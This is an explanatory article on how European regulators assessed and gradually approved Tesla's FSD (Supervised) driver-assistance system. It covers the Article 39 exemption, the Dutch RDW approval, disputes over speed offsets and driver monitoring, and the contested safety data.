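The main rules for systems like Tesla's are in UN Regulation 171, which took effect on 22 September 2024. The original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers "driver control assistance systems" and treats them as Level 2. The driver remains responsible at all times, even when the system starts a maneuver.

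The system must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver stops paying attention, it must warn them and eventually stop the car. The drafters acknowledged that drivers tend to supervise a good system less closely as they come to trust it, and that a monitoring system can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about something else.

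The 2024 text also prohibits a default speed offset, a setting that lets the car exceed each speed limit by a margin the driver chooses.

UN delegates have since loosened some of the rules. A first set of amendments allows systems to start maneuvers themselves and to skip some reminders to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a second set, which would let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-free on motorways and with hands on the wheel on other roads, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group that opposed the change. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but worried that the amendments would bring assistance too close to automated driving.

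Tesla wanted to go further still, with a system that allows hands-free driving in cities and on country roads. Traficom identified two other conflicts with existing rules. The software can match the speed of surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit, and it works as a single system from camera to steering, while the rules assume separate functions.

### The exemption for new technology

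Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 lets a manufacturer seek approval for technology that conflicts with existing rules. Under Chapter VII, *New Technologies or New Concepts*, the application must:

- explain why the technology conflicts with the rules;
- describe the measures that make it at least as safe as the rules would; and
- include test results that prove this.

Ford had already used Article 39 to get approval for BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on motorways.

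To get its exemption, Tesla legally has to show that FSD (Supervised) provides equivalent safety. It doesn't have to prove that the system prevents deaths, although that is the company's main public argument.

The first authority can issue a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. Other countries can accept this approval by notifying the first authority in writing. Member states vote on EU-wide approval in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favor, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

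EU-wide approval, which the member states are deciding on, would last at least 36 months and could carry restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles. The European Commission would have to start adapting the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology.

If the Commission formally refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. Cars built under it before then can still be sold in countries that accepted it. But Article 39 does not specify whether Tesla would have to turn off the system in older cars that received it through a software update.

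In November 2025, RDW wrote that if the vote failed to produce a majority, the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands and other countries could still adopt it. This outcome is milder, but the two accounts may be compatible, because the approval ends only after the Commission formally refuses it, and a vote without a majority might not lead to a refusal.

### The dispute over February 2026

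RDW and Tesla began an intensive testing program around the fall of 2024. On 22 November 2025, Tesla posted on X that RDW had committed to granting Dutch approval in February 2026, and urged Tesla drivers to thank it.

RDW replied that it and Tesla had agreed on a schedule under which Tesla was expected to *demonstrate* in February that its system met the standards. It remained to be seen whether they would keep to that schedule. RDW thanked the people who had written but asked others not to, because the messages took up its customer service staff's time and would not affect the timing.

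Tesla and RDW agreed on the month but disagreed about what would happen in it. RDW's account is more plausible, since an authority can't properly promise to approve a system before it has seen all the evidence. In January 2026, Musk said he hoped for European approval the following month, which would have required everything to go right.

RDW did not approve FSD (Supervised) in February. Tesla later named another date on X, and in response RDW confirmed only that the assessment was in its final phase. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* described the months before the decision as a tug-of-war in which Tesla made one announcement after another.

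### What RDW approved

The approval came on 10 April and covered only the Netherlands. Electrek (2026) noted that other countries could recognize the decision but did not have to.

Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but must keep their eyes on the road and be ready to steer at once, and sensors check that they do. If a driver seems inattentive, the car gives a series of warnings. If the driver still doesn't pay attention, they temporarily lose access to the system. Tesla must report to RDW on the system's performance every month, rather than once a year as the rules normally require.

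Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, RDW's head of type approvals, said drivers could use the system in all road conditions, including on narrow streets and routes used by cyclists (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*).

After questions in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW gave more details in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Its staff had spent more than 3,000 hours testing the system on tracks and public roads, in more than 1,000 test runs that included busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven in Europe with the system on, and compared test cars running FSD (Supervised) with recent Teslas that lacked it. Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected and analyzed the data.

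In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver strictly. By June, RDW had changed the wording to "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test in Article 39.

The public can't check either statement, because RDW has not released the test results. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) reported in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the safety documents confidential. RDW said releasing them would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets, but specialists in European vehicle-safety law thought it was withholding far too much. RDW could probably publish its pass marks and the number of failed test runs without revealing how the software works.

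### How the approval spread

| Date in 2026 | EU countries that had approved or endorsed the system |
|---|---|
| 10 April | 1 (the Netherlands) |
| Mid-June | A few |
| 8 October | 8, including Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic |
| Tesla's third-quarter results | 9 |
| Late November | 12, including Italy |

The number of users grew quickly too. In June, RDW counted nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system, which had driven about 24 million kilometers since April. By the fall, the system had more than 100,000 users in Europe and had driven about 160 million kilometers, according to press accounts of Tesla's third-quarter results. Only fairly new cars qualify. Traficom estimated that 6,500 cars in Finland had suitable hardware, or 0.24% of the country's passenger cars.

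Italy's endorsement in November left Tesla three countries short of the 15 it needs, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). The countries voting yes must also represent at least 65% of the EU's population, which is harder to achieve because most of the countries that acted early are small. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the population, so the other countries could not reach 65% without at least one of the three, even if they all voted yes.

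Tesla now appears to have the backing of all three large countries. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reported that Germany's transport minister came out in favor of fast approval in October. On 4 December, the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said that France would vote yes. Together with the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic, the three large countries have about 57% of the EU's population, so Tesla would need another 8%. It will probably get some of that from the smaller countries that have already accepted the Dutch approval.

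### What other regulators objected to

The most concrete objection was about speed. With the system RDW approved in April, drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit it detected by up to 50%, so it could drive at up to 75 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit.

Tesla argued that the offset gives drivers some flexibility when the software misreads a limit and the car would otherwise go too slowly, and that a car that sticks strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is going faster. Traficom acknowledged that any car can speed, with or without driver assistance, and that Tesla's software would not constantly drive at the maximum. But it pointed out that the setting also allows deliberate speeding, which is already very common in Finland.

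A Belgian safety group found in September that the system often misreads speed limits, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). The finding supports Tesla's point that drivers need a way to correct the car, but such errors also make a large offset more dangerous. If the software read a 50 km/h limit as 70, a 50% offset would let the car drive at 105 km/h.

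France was among the most vocal critics, mainly over speed and driver monitoring. It first said it would oppose the system as it stood, then announced in September that it would run its own tests. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened the monitoring and cut the maximum offset above the speed limit to 10%. According to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, RDW announced on 3 November that it had approved the changes. The system can now drive at up to 55 km/h on a 50 km/h street.

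Tesla also agreed to drop the name Full Self-Driving. RDW says the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, will appear on the car's display and in its manual. UN Regulation 171 had warned that misleading terms could make drivers rely too heavily on a system, and the California DMV made a similar argument in its case over "Autopilot".

Finland's concerns were broader, although Traficom viewed the system positively overall. It wanted to know whether a driver could regain control in time if the car suddenly made a mistake on an icy road. A driver with their hands in their lap has to reach for a wheel that may already be turning, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. Traficom also worried about overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills, where the cameras can't see far ahead. Tesla warns in its manual that the system works less well on sharp curves.

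ETSC doubted that a person can supervise such a capable system for long. In a letter to RDW, published as *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it asked how hands-free driving affects reaction times and how reliably the car detects a phone in the driver's hand. RDW's June explanation gave no figures on either. ETSC also cited the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that drivers' overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes.

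ETSC also objected to the procedure, complaining in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could open Europe's cities to hands-off driving on the basis of a single national approval. It had reason to worry, because many regulators relied heavily on the Dutch research. But Finland carried out its own assessment, France announced its own tests, and France, Germany and others got Tesla to change the product.

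### Tesla's safety argument

Tesla argues that FSD (Supervised) prevents crashes and that delaying its approval therefore leads to more deaths. Regulators support part of this argument. Traficom wrote that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, reacts faster in many situations, and could significantly reduce accidents caused by human error. RDW reported no "relevant incidents" in the first 24 million kilometers on Dutch roads.

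That distance is too short to reveal much about deaths, since the average American rate implies only about 0.2 deaths. RDW also did not define what counted as a relevant incident. The 160 million kilometers reported in the fall are more informative, but the same rate implies only about one death, so zero deaths would not be remarkable.

Tesla's own European study has more serious problems. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined it for a Reuters investigation, which appears in Claims Journal. The study compared Tesla's professional drivers using FSD (Supervised) with ordinary owners driving manually. Professionals know the system well, so their results may not carry over to customers. The FSD cars had also covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates.

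Tesla therefore counted driving behavior it considered a sign of danger, including honking, infrequent use of turn signals, hard cornering and automatic emergency braking. The idea is reasonable in principle, and California collects data on hard braking for a similar reason. But the researchers considered honking and turn signals poor indicators of crash risk. They thought hard braking was better, though nobody has firmly established how it relates to crash rates. All seven said the study provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

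Tesla had also shown regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands safety figures that researchers called misleading, according to *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026). RDW told Reuters that it did not rely on Tesla's statistics, but in June it had said that it did not rely *solely* on Tesla's data. RDW may have meant the American statistics in one case and the European test data in the other.

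The European comparison RDW did use may share a weakness with Tesla's study. If professionals drove the test cars, their skill could explain some of the good results. RDW's own 1,000 test runs don't depend on that comparison and are probably the best evidence for the approval, but their results are secret.

ETSC cited American insurance research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It wants proof that systems like Tesla's improve safety beyond the automatic braking and lane-keeping features already required in new European cars. This is a fair test of Tesla's public claim that the system saves lives, but it is stricter than the test in Article 39.

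### Whether European regulators held Tesla back

Reuters reports that Tesla has run a pressure campaign portraying regulators as bureaucrats blocking a life-saving technology. The timetable partly supports the complaint that Europe has been slow, mainly for the months after the Dutch approval.

| Expected | Who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch approval in February 2026 | Tesla and Musk | Approval on 10 April |
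| EU vote in October 2026 | Traficom, in June | No vote |
| Committee meeting on 1 December | RDW | Moved to 7 December, then to 15 December |
| EU approval in December | Musk, on 3 December | Not yet decided |

RDW took about 18 months to complete the Dutch stage, finishing within weeks of the target. That is a long time to test a product Tesla was already selling in the United States, but Tesla was asking for exemptions from rules that had only just taken effect.

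Tesla also repeatedly asked the Dutch authority, RDW, to scale back its examination and had some success in setting the terms of the tests, according to emails obtained by Reuters. Five experts on autonomous-vehicle regulation found RDW's friendly replies troubling and questioned its impartiality. RDW said that contact with manufacturers is routine in any assessment and doesn't compromise its independence. Either way, the emails suggest that RDW was not hostile to Tesla.

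The EU stage has been slower. In April, RDW notified the Commission that it planned to seek EU-wide approval, and ETSC thought at the time that the committee might approve the system within weeks. The committee discussed it at two meetings without voting. The third meeting was then moved twice without a stated reason, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (The Star, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the latest date. Musk can reasonably complain about the delays.

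But some of the delay came from Tesla's own choices. UN Regulation 171 had prohibited default speed offsets since September 2024, but Tesla still asked for one of 50%. It did not make the changes that France and Germany wanted until the fall of 2026. If it had started with a 10% offset and stricter monitoring, it might have won over the large countries months earlier.

From April on, any country could accept the Dutch approval by sending RDW a letter, without waiting for the committee. About 11 did so. Drivers in France had to wait because their government had doubts about the system.

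The harm from waiting depends on how much safer the system makes driving. In Finland, even if it prevented every fatal crash in the 6,500 eligible cars, it would reduce road deaths by only about 0.24%, assuming those cars are in fatal crashes as often as the average car. Traficom made a similar point about urgency when it gave the number of eligible cars. Larger effects, good or bad, would come later, when other manufacturers could sell similar systems.

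Tesla also has a commercial reason to want a quick decision. It has lost market share in Europe in recent years and faces strong competition from Chinese electric cars, and it has called approval key to raising its sales there.

On 3 December, Musk told shareholders that he expected approval in both the EU and China that month. This is more realistic than his January forecast, because Tesla now has most of the votes it needs. But ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published two days earlier, described a vote on 15 December only as possible. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission had also confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval. France has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and respond promptly to drivers' feedback.
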